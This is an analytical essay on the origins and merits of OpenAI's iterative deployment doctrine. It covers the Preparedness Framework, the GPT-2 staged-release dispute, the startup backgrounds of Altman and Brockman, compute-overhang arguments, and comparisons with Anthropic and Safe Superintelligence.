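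OpenAI attached conditions to continuous deployment. It said it was becoming more cautious as its systems got closer to AGI, and that it would act as if the risks were existential, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. It said it would "significantly change" its deployment plans if the dangers, such as helping malicious people or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. It also called for independent audits before new releases and for public standards on when a developer should stop training a model or withdraw one.

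The promise to change course makes iterative deployment conditional, but OpenAI didn't say what evidence would show that the balance had shifted, or who would decide. The first example it gave of such a shift, helping malicious people, was already happening on a small scale, since OpenAI had reported stopping hundreds of them on GPT-3. Without a threshold, each new release could look like one more small step, and outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

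In the same document, OpenAI wrote that a slow transition to superintelligence would be easier to make safe. But it expected the final stages to happen "pretty quickly" even if the beginning was slow, because AI would speed up AI research. The gradual learning that OpenAI recommended might therefore work well for years and then run short of time just when the systems became most dangerous. OpenAI's answer was that developers might need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, in addition to deploying iteratively.

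### The Preparedness Framework

In December 2023, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, which supplied some of the missing thresholds. OpenAI would test each new model for dangerous abilities in four areas: cybersecurity, acting autonomously, persuading individuals, and helping to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would rate the risk in each area as Low, Medium, High or Critical. According to OpenAI's 2024 comment, it would not deploy a model rated High or Critical unless safeguards brought the risk down to Medium or lower. It would not train a model if it expected the risk to stay Critical.

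Suppose tests show that a new model would give real help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus, and OpenAI rates its risk High. OpenAI could train the model to refuse such requests, add a filter that blocks the answers, and test again. If the remaining risk is Medium, it can release the model. If the filter is easy to get around, the model has to stay inside the company, even if it might be useful to everyone else and OpenAI might learn a lot from releasing it.

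This acts as a check before the cycle of release, observation and correction begins. OpenAI can release a model and improve its safeguards against ordinary harms, such as spam, as people find ways around them, but it has to identify catastrophic dangers before release, because people could die if it found them afterward. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for one such danger, the ability to help create biological threats, and concluded that the model added no significant risk.

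The gate depends on laboratory tests, but OpenAI justifies iterative deployment by saying that laboratory tests miss things. In the same comment, it repeated its earlier statement that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and called the science of evaluating AI risks nascent. The two positions are compatible, because testers can look for a few specified abilities more reliably than they can predict everything the public will do. Still, if the tests miss an ability, it passes through the gate and OpenAI discovers it after release, like any other fault.

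In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and stopped testing persuasion before release as one of the tracked dangers. It now deals with manipulation and disinformation mainly through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, whom Fortune did not name, thought the change was reasonable because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before deployment.

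The researcher is probably right that persuasion is hard to test for, because whether a message persuades someone depends on who reads it, what else they have read, and how often they see it, and a laboratory can reproduce only some of this. But that difficulty doesn't make the danger smaller. OpenAI stopped checking for persuasion in advance and now watches for it afterwards, an approach poorly suited to manipulation because people misled by a machine will rarely know it or complain. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A competitor's release could therefore lead OpenAI to loosen its own requirements, although it promised to announce any such change and to make it only if overall risk did not rise meaningfully.

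### A continuous world

Shortly before that revision, OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*, in which it explained iterative deployment as the result of a change in how it expected AGI to arrive. OpenAI wrote that it used to see AGI as a "discontinuous" moment, when systems that could solve only toy problems would suddenly become able to change the world. If so, experience with today's systems would teach little about the system that could change the world, and a company could only practice for it by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI said it took this approach with GPT-2.

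OpenAI now believed in a "continuous" world of gradual improvement, where the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, keeping a model from the public harms safety as well as business, because the company and society miss the lessons. OpenAI therefore concluded that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". It thought differing expectations about AI progress also explained the reactions to ChatGPT. People who expected a sudden jump saw the launch as a setback for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn.

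This was a stronger claim than OpenAI had made in 2022, when it reported what it had learned from deploying GPT-3 and noted that other developers might reasonably choose differently. By 2025 it was presenting deployment as the approach that follows from how AI develops. It still allowed for restricted access, but mainly as a response to unusual danger. In 2022, starting with a small group of users had been part of the normal procedure.

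Even if AI improves continuously, which is a separate question, that doesn't mean a company should release each model widely and soon. A pilot with a hundred customers is also deployment, and so is a release in four stages over nine months. Continuous improvement makes lessons from one system more relevant to the next, but it doesn't determine how many people need to use a system before the company learns them.

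### What was GPT-2 a lesson in?

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, helped decide how to release GPT-2, and he later accused the company of rewriting the history of that decision. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he praised most of the 2025 text but wrote that GPT-2's release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and many security experts had thanked it for its caution. Brundage said none of this rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

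OpenAI's documents from the time mostly support him. In February 2019, OpenAI listed fears about spam, impersonation and fake news, none of which required a sudden leap to AGI. It had already written in its Charter that it expected AI to have broad effects before AGI arrived. Some evidence supports the idea of a rehearsal. OpenAI hoped in February that its decision would serve as a case study, and it finished the staged release in November partly for the benefit of "developers of future powerful models". But rehearsing also makes sense if AI progress is continuous, because people practise on small problems when they expect the larger ones to be similar.

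"100% consistent" slightly overstates the case, however. OpenAI began by withholding the model and adopted staged release three months later. It released different sizes of one model, while iterative deployment usually means releasing successive systems, and it learned more from research partners than from watching the public. It also published the weights, so it could not recall a version after release. Brundage was there and knows more about the discussions than the documents show, but he co-wrote both the GPT-2 announcement and the 2022 post, which gives him a reason to defend them.

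OpenAI has told this history in three ways. In its 2024 comment, it described GPT-2's staged release as the first of several experiences that taught it how to release AI, and said that seeing no significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full model. In 2025, it used GPT-2 as an example of the approach it had left behind. In *Our principles*, Altman, like Brundage, traced iterative deployment to the GPT-2 episode. Like OpenAI in 2025, he considered the caution unnecessary, calling the original worry obviously "misplaced" in retrospect.

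The dispute affects who has to prove what before the next release. Brundage saw the 2025 text as setting up a burden of proof under which people with concerns are treated as alarmists and must show overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. Viewing the caution over GPT-2 as an overreaction would suggest demanding better evidence of danger before delaying a model again, while viewing it as a good use of staged release would suggest that a developer who doesn't know whether a model is dangerous should start small and expand access as evidence comes in.

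We can't tell which of these lessons is right from the fact that nothing went wrong. Suppose a company believes there is a one in ten chance that releasing a model immediately would do serious damage, and that a few months of staged release would reveal the problem in time. If it is right about the odds, nine out of ten such delays will prevent nothing. In hindsight, the worry could look misplaced in any of those nine cases, but preventing the damage in the tenth might still justify the policy. To show that OpenAI was wrong in 2019, a critic would need to show either that the chance of harm was already negligible given what people knew then, or that the drawbacks of a nine-month delay outweighed the benefits of caution.

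Mowshowitz similarly argues that the point of iterative deployment is to test whether a model is harmful while the developer can still turn it off, though he accepts that the concerns about GPT-2 look silly now. OpenAI had that control only over the versions of GPT-2 it had not yet published. Nobody could switch off the 355-million-parameter version after its release in May 2019, but OpenAI could still have withheld the full model if the smaller one had caused trouble. Mowshowitz also argues that iterative deployment is useful only if the developer uses it partly to find out when to stop.

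Brundage's critics could fairly reply that caution also has drawbacks. Researchers outside OpenAI had to wait for a model that turned out to be harmless, and some academics suspected that the company was exaggerating the danger for publicity. Brundage was not asking developers to prove every model safe before release, which would delay or prevent many useful systems. GPT-2's staged release didn't require such proof either. OpenAI published the full model after finding that extremists could adapt it and that tools for detecting its text were not good enough.

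Altman's principles are closer to that approach than his verdict on GPT-2 suggests. He promises in the same essay that OpenAI will err "on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relax its constraints as evidence accumulates. In February 2019 OpenAI was uncertain about GPT-2, so it released a small version, and by November it had enough evidence to release the full version.

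## What did OpenAI's leaders bring from the startup world?

In spring 2024, Sam Altman told Stanford students that it was "important to ship early and often and we believe in iterative deployment". He then gave a single set of reasons for both the startup rule and OpenAI's doctrine. The transcript, Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024), is the most direct evidence that he connects the two. But he was speaking at a seminar for aspiring entrepreneurs, so he had reason to use their language, and using it doesn't show that one idea produced the other. His career and his decisions at OpenAI are better evidence on that question.

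### Sam Altman

Altman was 19 when he started Loopt, a social app for mobile phones, and he left Stanford after two years to run it. Another company bought it seven years later. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, the interviewer called Loopt a failed startup, and Altman said he had been unhappy with how it went. If he came to trust the startup method, it was probably because of what he saw at Y Combinator. Its office was close to Loopt's, and he spent a lot of time there talking to its co-founders Graham and Jessica Livingston. He later worked with hundreds of companies as its president.

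He also tried to change Y Combinator. Under him, it funded companies working on supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and synthetic biology, and he looked for AGI projects to support. He remembers OpenAI as one of six research projects at the accelerator, though in 2016 he listed four. So he came to OpenAI with an interest in slow, expensive technology as well as years of experience telling founders to move quickly.

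Sam Altman's time at Y Combinator influenced how OpenAI released GPT-3. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), Altman recalls that nobody at OpenAI could work out what product to build with the model. He had noticed "across many, many YC companies" that offering an API usually turns out well, so OpenAI offered one and hoped somebody else would find a use for the model. In 2020 OpenAI had published other reasons for the API, including control over misuse, and those may have mattered just as much.

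OpenAI then watched its users, as Altman used to tell founders to do. As he remembers it, only a few copywriting companies built real businesses on GPT-3. But developers kept chatting with the model in the Playground, a web page for trying it out, even though it was terrible at conversation. This helped persuade OpenAI to build ChatGPT.

OpenAI originally planned to launch its chatbot with GPT-4. Altman told Stratechery that he and some colleagues began to worry about releasing a much better model and a chat interface at the same time, because people who had seen neither would feel that a machine was passing for human. He wanted to release the interface first, with the weaker GPT-3.5. Most of his colleagues thought GPT-3.5 wasn't good enough, but he eventually told them to go ahead.

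This launch is the clearest case of Altman using an early, unimpressive release to give the public a smaller change to adjust to. But he described it this way more than two years later, and Brockman remembers the purpose as more practical, to get the servers ready for GPT-4. The two men may have had different reasons for supporting the launch.

Watching other startups had taught Altman to recognise runaway growth after the launch, but not to predict it. Traffic fell every night, and each time his colleagues decided the excitement was over, but the next day's peak was higher. By the fifth day he recognised the pattern from Reddit, Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe, and he called the company together to warn them how much work was coming.

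#### What he told the Stanford students

The interviewer at Stanford said OpenAI had used up $520 million in a year and asked Altman how it would earn a return. Altman replied that ChatGPT was "mildly embarrassing at best" and that GPT-4 was the dumbest model the students would ever have to use again. He then turned to shipping early and iterative deployment, saying that OpenAI would not be a good neighbour if it built AGI in a basement while the rest of the world carried on unaware.

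Some of the benefits Altman listed would be familiar to any founder. OpenAI learns what people want and where the model works or fails by releasing its products. He also wanted to give leaders and institutions time to react and let society "co-evolve" with the technology, which founders don't usually worry about. Altman treated these benefits as one argument, although institutions need more time to react than a company needs to learn from its customers.

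He said that people want a gradual rollout because "AI and surprise don't go well together". He acknowledged that future developments could make iterative deployment a bad strategy, but didn't say which ones. When a student asked about deploying AGI responsibly, he said that more capable models would have to meet a higher bar, and he praised outside audits and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But his main answer to growing danger was that OpenAI would need to deploy "even more iteratively", with smaller updates and closer monitoring, though he admitted that it wasn't obvious how.

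Altman also gave a reason to discount his own confidence. When asked about his most dangerous weakness, he said he was probably too pro-technology. He explained that this outlook had been strongly reinforced because it had served him well, but that it wasn't always true, and when it had been wrong it had been "pretty bad for a lot of people".

### Greg Brockman

Greg Brockman dropped out of Harvard and then MIT, joined Stripe in 2010, and became its chief technology officer before leaving in 2015. He talks more about learning to understand a difficult subject there than about releasing early. He told Stratechery that card networks still used a message format from the 1980s, and Stripe's engineers had to understand it well enough to hide it behind something simple. He called this skill "very transferable" to OpenAI. OpenAI's first product was also an API that spared developers from dealing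 with a complicated system.

Brockman also brought Stripe's pace to OpenAI. At Stripe, he and his colleagues once stayed up all night to connect the company to the card networks, a job that was supposed to take nine months. Missing the deadline by a day would have meant waiting another month. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, he told Stripe co-founder John Collison a similar story about OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2. At an international tournament, the program lost a game to a professional who used an item that had not appeared in its training. The team worked until 4 a.m. to start training it with the item, and after more changes it beat the world's top player.

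This is a small example of releasing, observing and correcting. An outsider did something the developers hadn't thought of, and they fixed the gap within days. The conditions were also favourable, because everyone could see that the program had lost, the team knew why, and they had lost only one game.

Brockman has long cared about feedback, but he has used the word to mean different things. Stratechery's interviewer recalled that when Brockman became Stripe's technology chief, he wrote that he was losing his "feedback loops", meaning his own contact with the product, and needed to return to coding. In his April 2023 TED talk, transcribed in *跟TED演讲学英文*, he described how people train a model by rating its answers. He compared ChatGPT's thumbs-down button to a signal that shows OpenAI's staff where they need to gather more feedback.

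His best example came from Khan Academy, an online education organisation that OpenAI had shown GPT-4. Khan Academy's staff found that the model didn't check students' mathematics and would build on a wrong answer. Its founder, Sal Khan, spent 20 hours giving feedback alongside OpenAI's team, and over a couple of months they taught the model to point out mistakes. OpenAI was able to learn about an important flaw from a user who understood good teaching, without needing millions of users.

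In the same talk, Brockman explained why good feedback gets harder to provide. If you ask a child to tidy a room and inspect only the floor, he said, you may be teaching the child to stuff the toys into the closet. He told TED's Chris Anderson, in an exchange that The Hammock Papers reproduces, that even judging a summary of a book means reading the whole book. Stripe rarely had this problem because a shopkeeper can tell whether a payment has arrived, but a ChatGPT user may be pleased with a wrong answer.

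Anderson asked whether there was a huge risk of something terrible emerging. Brockman answered that AI's contact with the world has effects of its own, which is one reason OpenAI thinks it so important to "deploy incrementally". According to TwinMind's automatic summary of the session, *The Inside Story of ChatGPT's Astonishing Potential*, the idea of developing AI in secret until it was perfect terrified him.

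Altman compares gradual release with building AI in a basement, which is much the same alternative. Almost any gradual release looks wise by that comparison. Brockman's fear of secrecy is a good reason to involve people outside the company, but a small pilot would also do that.

In September 2026, the interviewer for Stratechery described OpenAI's philosophy as "get things out in the world, experiment, see what happens, and react from there". He added that OpenAI preferred evidence to theorising about the future and that Brockman had been a vocal supporter of this approach. He then asked whether OpenAI itself was an experiment. Brockman talked about OpenAI's record and its changing leadership team, but neither accepted nor disputed the interviewer's description of its philosophy.

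Brockman had said something similar on Cheeky Pint, where he argued that "you have to let reality hit you cold, hard in the face". But he was talking about research, and said that you have to make an AI system work rather than persuade people that it does. That attitude would be just as natural in a machine-learning researcher who had never worked at a startup.

### How the company works

OpenAI's leaders deliberately organised the ChatGPT team like a startup. In the summer of 2022, Brockman and a few engineers, designers and researchers took over a room and began trying out product ideas. Evan Morikawa, the group's first engineering manager, told Gergely (2023) in *Inside OpenAI* that the group had its own code and computers, and that everyone worked close together in the office. They were looking for product-market fit, the startup term for having a product that many people want. The engineers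 who built OpenAI's API had worked the same way, and Morikawa expected the company to keep using this "fractal startup" approach for new products.

Researchers worked in the product team and ran their own A/B tests because, as Morikawa explains, making ChatGPT's answers shorter or more accurate looks like a request for a new feature but often requires changing the model. The arrangement also got prototypes to the public quickly. In 2023 ChatGPT gained a paid subscription in February, GPT-4 and plug-ins in March, web browsing in May, and voice and image features in September.

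Calvin French-Owen, a co-founder of the data company Segment, worked at OpenAI from May 2024 until the summer of 2025 and published an account of it that July, according to Gizmodo's *An Engineer's Diary Reveals the Human Cost*. When he arrived, he asked about the next quarter's roadmap and was told there wasn't one, he writes in calv.info's *Reflections on OpenAI*. OpenAI later adopted one. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and others joined if the work looked promising. He noticed how many engineers had come from Meta and thought OpenAI resembled Meta in its early days.

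He helped build Codex, an agent that writes software and shares its name with OpenAI's earlier coding model. A team of about 17 went from the first line of code to launch in seven weeks, working most weekends and often until midnight. "It reminded me of being back at YC," he wrote. But the seven weeks don't include all the work behind Codex. In November 2024, OpenAI had set a goal of launching a coding agent, several prototypes already existed, and the team relied on models and infrastructure that other groups had built. He doesn't say how long OpenAI tested Codex for safety.

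Codex also had a wider reach than a Y Combinator launch. The team had worked like a startup, but OpenAI put Codex in ChatGPT's sidebar, which gave it the audience of one of the world's largest internet companies. People began using it at once, and within 53 days it had proposed 630,000 code changes in public projects alone.

French-Owen found more safety work at OpenAI than its critics had led him to expect. He saw more attention to "practical" risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, than to "theoretical" ones, such as an AI seeking power. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that prefers evidence from use to predictions, although OpenAI began working on the biological weapons risk before any user had built one. He was one of 3,000 employees and worked on products, so he may have missed research elsewhere in the company.

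Fidji Simo ran Facebook's main app and then the grocery-delivery company Instacart before joining OpenAI. In her anniversary post, she writes that OpenAI adopted iterative deployment because "no one can anticipate every edge case up front", which is nearly the same reason founders give for launching early.

Simo also writes that other companies often leave safety to a separate team that checks a product just before launch, but that at OpenAI it is everyone's job. Engineers who think about safety from the start will probably build safer products. But a separate team can block a launch that everyone else wants, and a company under pressure to ship needs someone with that power.

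### "Against all of the YC advice"

In a May 2023 conversation with Collison, Altman said OpenAI had gone against all of Y Combinator's advice. It took four and a half years to launch a product, he expected it to need more capital than any startup in Silicon Valley's history, and it was building technology without knowing who its customers would be or what they would use it for. *Sam Altman lists the startup rules ChatGPT maker OpenAI broke* (Mollman, 2023) reports that when potential investors told him he was doing it wrong, he told them not to invest.

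The long wait suggests that OpenAI's founders did not simply apply what they had learned from startups. Altman told Sequoia Capital that in 2016 the laboratory was about 14 people looking at whiteboards and wondering what to do. They worked on video games and a robot hand. Altman told the Stanford students that the team had not expected ever to have a product. Before it released the API, OpenAI considered building a chatbot but decided that its models weren't good enough, whereas Y Combinator would have told a founder with a mediocre chatbot to launch it.

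OpenAI also ignored the advice about money. Graham wanted startups to spend little so that they could afford more attempts. At Stanford, Altman said he didn't care whether OpenAI spent $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it could pay its bills and eventually created far more value than it spent. OpenAI can still change ChatGPT's features cheaply and often. But training a new frontier model is so expensive that the company gets few attempts, so it can't run that part of its business like a web startup.

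Founders are also supposed to begin with a customer's problem. "We did everything in reverse," Brockman said on Cheeky Pint. After training GPT-3, he and his colleagues listed about a hundred possible products. They considered selling to hospitals, but that would have meant becoming a medical company, and Brockman said specialising felt like giving up "on the AGI dream" (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI ignored the ‘have a problem to solve’ rule*). An API let them avoid choosing a single industry. Brockman felt that this went against every instinct he had as a builder and that the project was "totally doomed", but OpenAI needed a product to keep raising money and he saw no other way. He believes the first paying customer was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game.

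Simo found a similar approach in 2025. Sora, OpenAI's video model, began as research into how AI could understand physics, and the idea for a Sora app came only after staff saw what the second version could do. She writes that OpenAI is comfortable building "toward capabilities before use cases", and that staff often debate whether even a successful product would distract them from AGI.

This is strong evidence that the former startup people who ran OpenAI didn't simply follow the startup manual from the beginning. It is much weaker evidence that they had no influence on how OpenAI releases its work. The rules Altman says they broke concern when to start selling, how much to spend and what to build. A company can break all of them and still, once it has something to show, release it early and learn from the response, as OpenAI has mostly done since 2020. Altman's *Startup Playbook* had also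 made some allowance for companies with difficult technology, so OpenAI was less of an exception than he suggested to Collison.

He may also have enjoyed the story. Shortly after the conversation with Collison, he posted that ChatGPT had no social features or built-in sharing and required users to sign up, and that he was "seriously questioning the years of advice i gave to startups". But OpenAI launched ChatGPT with few features and added more later, as Graham had told founders to do.

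### Which habits carried over

The strongest evidence is that OpenAI's leaders brought the startup habit of staying in contact with users. Altman credits Y Combinator's companies with teaching him that APIs tend to succeed, and OpenAI found its most important product by noticing what developers did in the Playground. OpenAI's speed also seems to come from startups, since Morikawa and French-Owen both compared their teams to startups without anyone accusing them of recklessness. But long hours alone would be weak evidence, because researchers also work through the night.

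OpenAI's distrust of theory is harder to trace. Altman told Sequoia Capital that there was "no master plan" and that he had never seen people who worked backwards from a grand strategy "really massively succeed". Investors learn this sort of lesson from watching many companies. Brockman reached a similar view through research. On the Dota program, he at first set dates for beating particular players, missed them, and concluded that he could schedule experiments but not results. The two backgrounds probably reinforced each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

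Y Combinator tells founders to let growth guide almost everything. Simo says that OpenAI designs its products to help people achieve their goals, not to maximise the time they spend using them. But French-Owen writes that the company measured everything in "pro subs", meaning paid subscriptions. Both could be true, because people will pay for a product that helps them. Still, subscriptions are much easier to measure than improvements in people's lives, so staff under pressure will probably focus more on subscriptions.

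OpenAI's practice of releasing a model in stages seems to owe little to startups. Altman, a former president of Y Combinator, told Stratechery that "some people" had been very concerned about GPT-2, and he spoke of "the people who made those decisions" as if he had not been one of them. Those people included Brundage, who worked on policy. If Altman's memory is right, OpenAI's first staged release came from staff who were worried about misuse. Altman later regretted some of the language they had used.

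Impatience with anyone who slows a decision down is the startup habit that fits worst with this caution. Altman complained to Sequoia Capital's audience about large companies whose information security council meets once a year to decide which applications employees may use, and said it was painful to watch. He is probably right about office software, where a bad choice is usually easy to reverse. But someone who has spent years watching startups beat such companies may come to see every slow review as waste, including one that would have found a dangerous fault in a model.

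## What else could explain the doctrine?

OpenAI could have arrived at its policy of releasing models early and in steps without any influence from startup culture. Its leaders might have based the policy on their beliefs about how AI will develop, on their own staff's research into how to publish risky models, or on the need for money. These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things about when the doctrine appeared, who holds it and what it contains.

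| Explanation | When the doctrine should appear | Who should hold it | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup background | As soon as OpenAI has something to release | Mainly people who have built or funded startups | Fast launches, modest first versions, close attention to users |
| Beliefs about AI | When the leaders come to expect gradual progress, or to want it | Anyone who shares the beliefs, whatever their career | Early development, small steps, time for society to adapt |
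| Policy research | When staff begin studying misuse, even if there is no product | Policy and safety staff | Restricted access, outside testers, pauses between stages |
| Money and competition | When OpenAI needs investors and customers | People responsible for revenue, and rivals in the same position | Wide, paid access, and quicker releases when rivals are close |

### Starting early in order to go slowly

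Altman's argument about AI depends on timelines and takeoff, which people often confuse. Timelines are how long it takes to build the first AGI, and takeoff is how quickly that AGI leads to much more powerful successors. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". Altman thought short timelines would make it easier for developers to coordinate and leave less of a "compute overhang". Readers on the web forum LessWrong picked out the quoted passage in *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and Beyond*.

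A compute overhang is computing power that accumulates before anyone knows how to build AGI with it. Suppose that running one AGI takes 1,000 chips. If researchers discover how to build it when the largest company owns 2,000 chips, that company can run two copies and has to buy more chips to run a third. If they discover it ten years later, and the company has doubled its stock of chips every two years, it owns 64,000 chips and can run 64 copies immediately. If the copies can do AI research, progress could suddenly become very fast. Altman preferred a slow takeoff because it would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

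The argument is stronger against some kinds of delay than others. One LessWrong commenter distinguished between researchers who work steadily for ten years before they succeed and researchers who stop for ten years and then build AGI almost at once. Chips pile up unused during a pause, but developers who keep working use them as they arrive, so a late AGI need not be a sudden one. The discussion also covered the opposite problem, that the overhang might already be large if AGI were built soon, while companies still had plenty of room to spend more on computing.

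Even if Altman is right, his argument is a reason to build AI early, but not to release it early. A laboratory could build models as fast as it could afford to, using just as many chips, and show them only to its own staff and a few regulators. To justify early release, OpenAI also needs its claims that it learns from users and that society needs time to adjust. Release may even work against a slow takeoff. One commenter thought that ChatGPT "did massively accelerate race dynamics", which would shorten timelines and make coordination harder.

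The same commenter suspected that the overhang argument was a "post-hoc rationalization" of what Altman wanted to do anyway. Critics later found support for this in his plans to raise money for making AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* contrasts those plans with his stated wish for a slow takeoff, since more chips mean more computing power is available for a sudden one. Altman could reply that only idle chips form an overhang, and that OpenAI would keep its chips busy. That reply is weak because a company can quickly move chips from answering customers' questions to running a newly discovered AGI.

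Some evidence supports Altman. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 paper described postponing the release to avoid speeding up the field. A company that only wanted an excuse to hurry would have had little reason to wait.

The dates are less helpful to him. He published the overhang argument in February 2023, four years after OpenAI released the first version of GPT-2 and more than two years after it offered GPT-3 through an API. He may have held the belief for years before publishing it, but OpenAI's own 2025 account is that it handled GPT-2 cautiously because it then expected AGI to arrive suddenly. If so, a belief in gradual progress can't have produced the staged release. If Brundage is right instead, the staged release didn't depend on any view about sudden jumps. Either way, the belief can only explain what OpenAI did afterwards.

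### Staff who studied how to release models

Policy research explains the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 much better than startup culture does. OpenAI adopted staged release about a year before it had anything to sell, and the idea seems to have come from staff who were worried about misuse. Startup advice has no equivalent of the pauses between versions or the early access for outside researchers. OpenAI also wasn't trying to win paying customers with GPT-2, which anyone could download and run.

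After 2020, policy research explains the precautions OpenAI attached to its releases better than it explains why OpenAI released so much. It accounts for the review of each developer's application and the limits on how much text customers could generate, but not for the decision to offer ChatGPT to everyone at once. People who study risky publications may well recommend publishing less, as OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter that it expected to do.

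Some people at OpenAI did reach similar ideas through safety research. Joshua Achiam studied physics and aerospace engineering, took a doctorate at Berkeley, and joined OpenAI in 2017, where he first worked on technical safety. In a talk published by OpenAI (2026), he said he gradually came to see some safety questions as "negotiation with society as a whole about what counts as acceptable risk". People have to say which outcomes they find acceptable, and developers must then turn the answers into specifications for the technology.

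Achiam also thinks society has little time to adapt. The agricultural revolution took millennia and the industrial revolution centuries, he said, whereas AI systems went from producing near-gibberish in 2015 to solving hard research problems in 2025. He believes social change is already lagging behind the technology. He isn't sure markets will adapt quickly enough either, and favours new or larger social safety nets.

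This is close to the idea in iterative deployment that startups lack, that society has to adjust to each system before the next one arrives. But Achiam didn't argue in these remarks that companies must release models early to hold the negotiation. Citizens could also discuss a small trial or a public demonstration. And by then he had spent more than eight years at OpenAI, so he may have absorbed some of the company's thinking as well as contributed to it.

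### Money and competition

OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019 because it needed more money than it could raise as a nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API to its first approved users in June 2020. OpenAI took on investors, then built a product, and then argued that products make AI safer, which is the order one would expect if commerce drove the doctrine. GPT-2 fits this explanation less well, because OpenAI announced the model and its decision to withhold it in February 2019, before either the subsidiary or the investment.

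OpenAI knew that money could distort its decisions. In 2023 it said it had capped its shareholders' returns so that it would not be "incentivized to attempt to capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. It added that the nonprofit could override for-profit interests and even cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it. The cap reduced the reward for an enormous success but did little about the pressure to earn enough to keep going, because investors would still lose everything they had put in if the company ran out of money.

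Commercial pressure can shape a doctrine even when everyone involved is sincere. Suppose a paying ChatGPT user asks for the total of her travel expenses, gets the wrong figure and points out the mistake. The conversation reveals a fault in the model and may help OpenAI train a better one, which would give her a reason to keep paying. Because the same release brings OpenAI a safety lesson, a product improvement and revenue, its staff seldom have to ask which of these they wanted most.

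The commercial explanation best accounts for the size of OpenAI's releases. A few thousand selected testers could teach the company a lot, but they could not pay for the next model. Products also change who works at a company. Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that a laboratory with a product needs many engineers and salespeople, and that much of its research has to go into product features. Once a company has hired these people, many of their jobs depend on the next release.

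Direct evidence about motives is thinner. According to a 2021 *Financial Times* report quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, the researchers who founded Anthropic left OpenAI after disagreements about the direction it took following Microsoft's investment. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and the quoted sentence doesn't specify whether the disagreements were about product releases. It suggests that the investment changed OpenAI, but not that the investment produced iterative deployment.

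### Two laboratories founded by people who left

Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but at first kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and tried to be careful even about demonstrating what its best models could do. Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

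Anthropic was as committed as OpenAI to learning by experiment. It wrote that methods for finding and fixing safety problems "will require iterative development", and that some of them only work on large models. But it expected most of its evidence to come from training and testing models, which a laboratory can do without releasing them. Members of its founding team had led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI. They shared OpenAI's preference for evidence over theory and still concluded, in 2022, that they should hold a model back. A preference for evidence therefore doesn't by itself lead to early release.

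Since then the two companies have become more alike, and Anthropic now releases new models at a similar pace to OpenAI. This is harder to explain if beliefs about AI determine release policy, because the companies began with different attitudes to release. In 2023 Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and wrote that it should act as though this might be true until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. OpenAI gave more weight to learning from deployment. The two companies may have converged because both need customers to pay for frontier models.

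Anthropic's stated reasoning offers another explanation. Holding back a model might slow the race if it is far ahead of anything public, but achieves much less if rivals have already released similar ones. After ChatGPT launched, Anthropic therefore had less to gain from holding models back, whether or not it also wanted revenue. On both explanations, a company's caution depends on what its competitors have already released. The startup backgrounds of OpenAI's leaders don't explain this dependence, although one of their decisions helped bring it about.

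Sutskever went further than Anthropic. His company Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, planned a "straight shot", with no product before superintelligence. When Patel asked him in November 2025 whether this was still the plan, he answered "Maybe." He saw merit in staying out of what he called the rat race, because companies competing in the market have to make difficult trade-offs. But he also saw a lot of value in the most powerful AI being out in the world.

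He told Patel that over the past year he had come to place more importance on AI being deployed "incrementally and in advance". He said future AI is very hard to imagine, even for most people who build it, and that reading an essay about it is no substitute for seeing it work. He compared the difficulty to that of a young person trying to imagine being old and frail. The Decoder reported his remarks as a concession that gradual release might be necessary to show society what AI can do.

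The change was smaller than it may sound. Sutskever said only that it might affect his company's plans. He also said the original plan already called for releasing a superintelligence gradually, so the open question was what to release first. He pictured a system like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn, and becomes a programmer or a doctor through trial and error on the job.

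Sutskever's reason also differs from a founder's. Patel presented him with an argument close to Raymond's for early release, that aeroplanes and Linux became more reliable because people used them and engineers corrected the failures. Sutskever responded by discussing gradual release in general. His own argument was that governments, the public and AI companies would take safety more seriously once they saw powerful AI. This supports the belief explanation, because a career researcher whose company had nothing to sell moved towards gradual release by thinking about AI.

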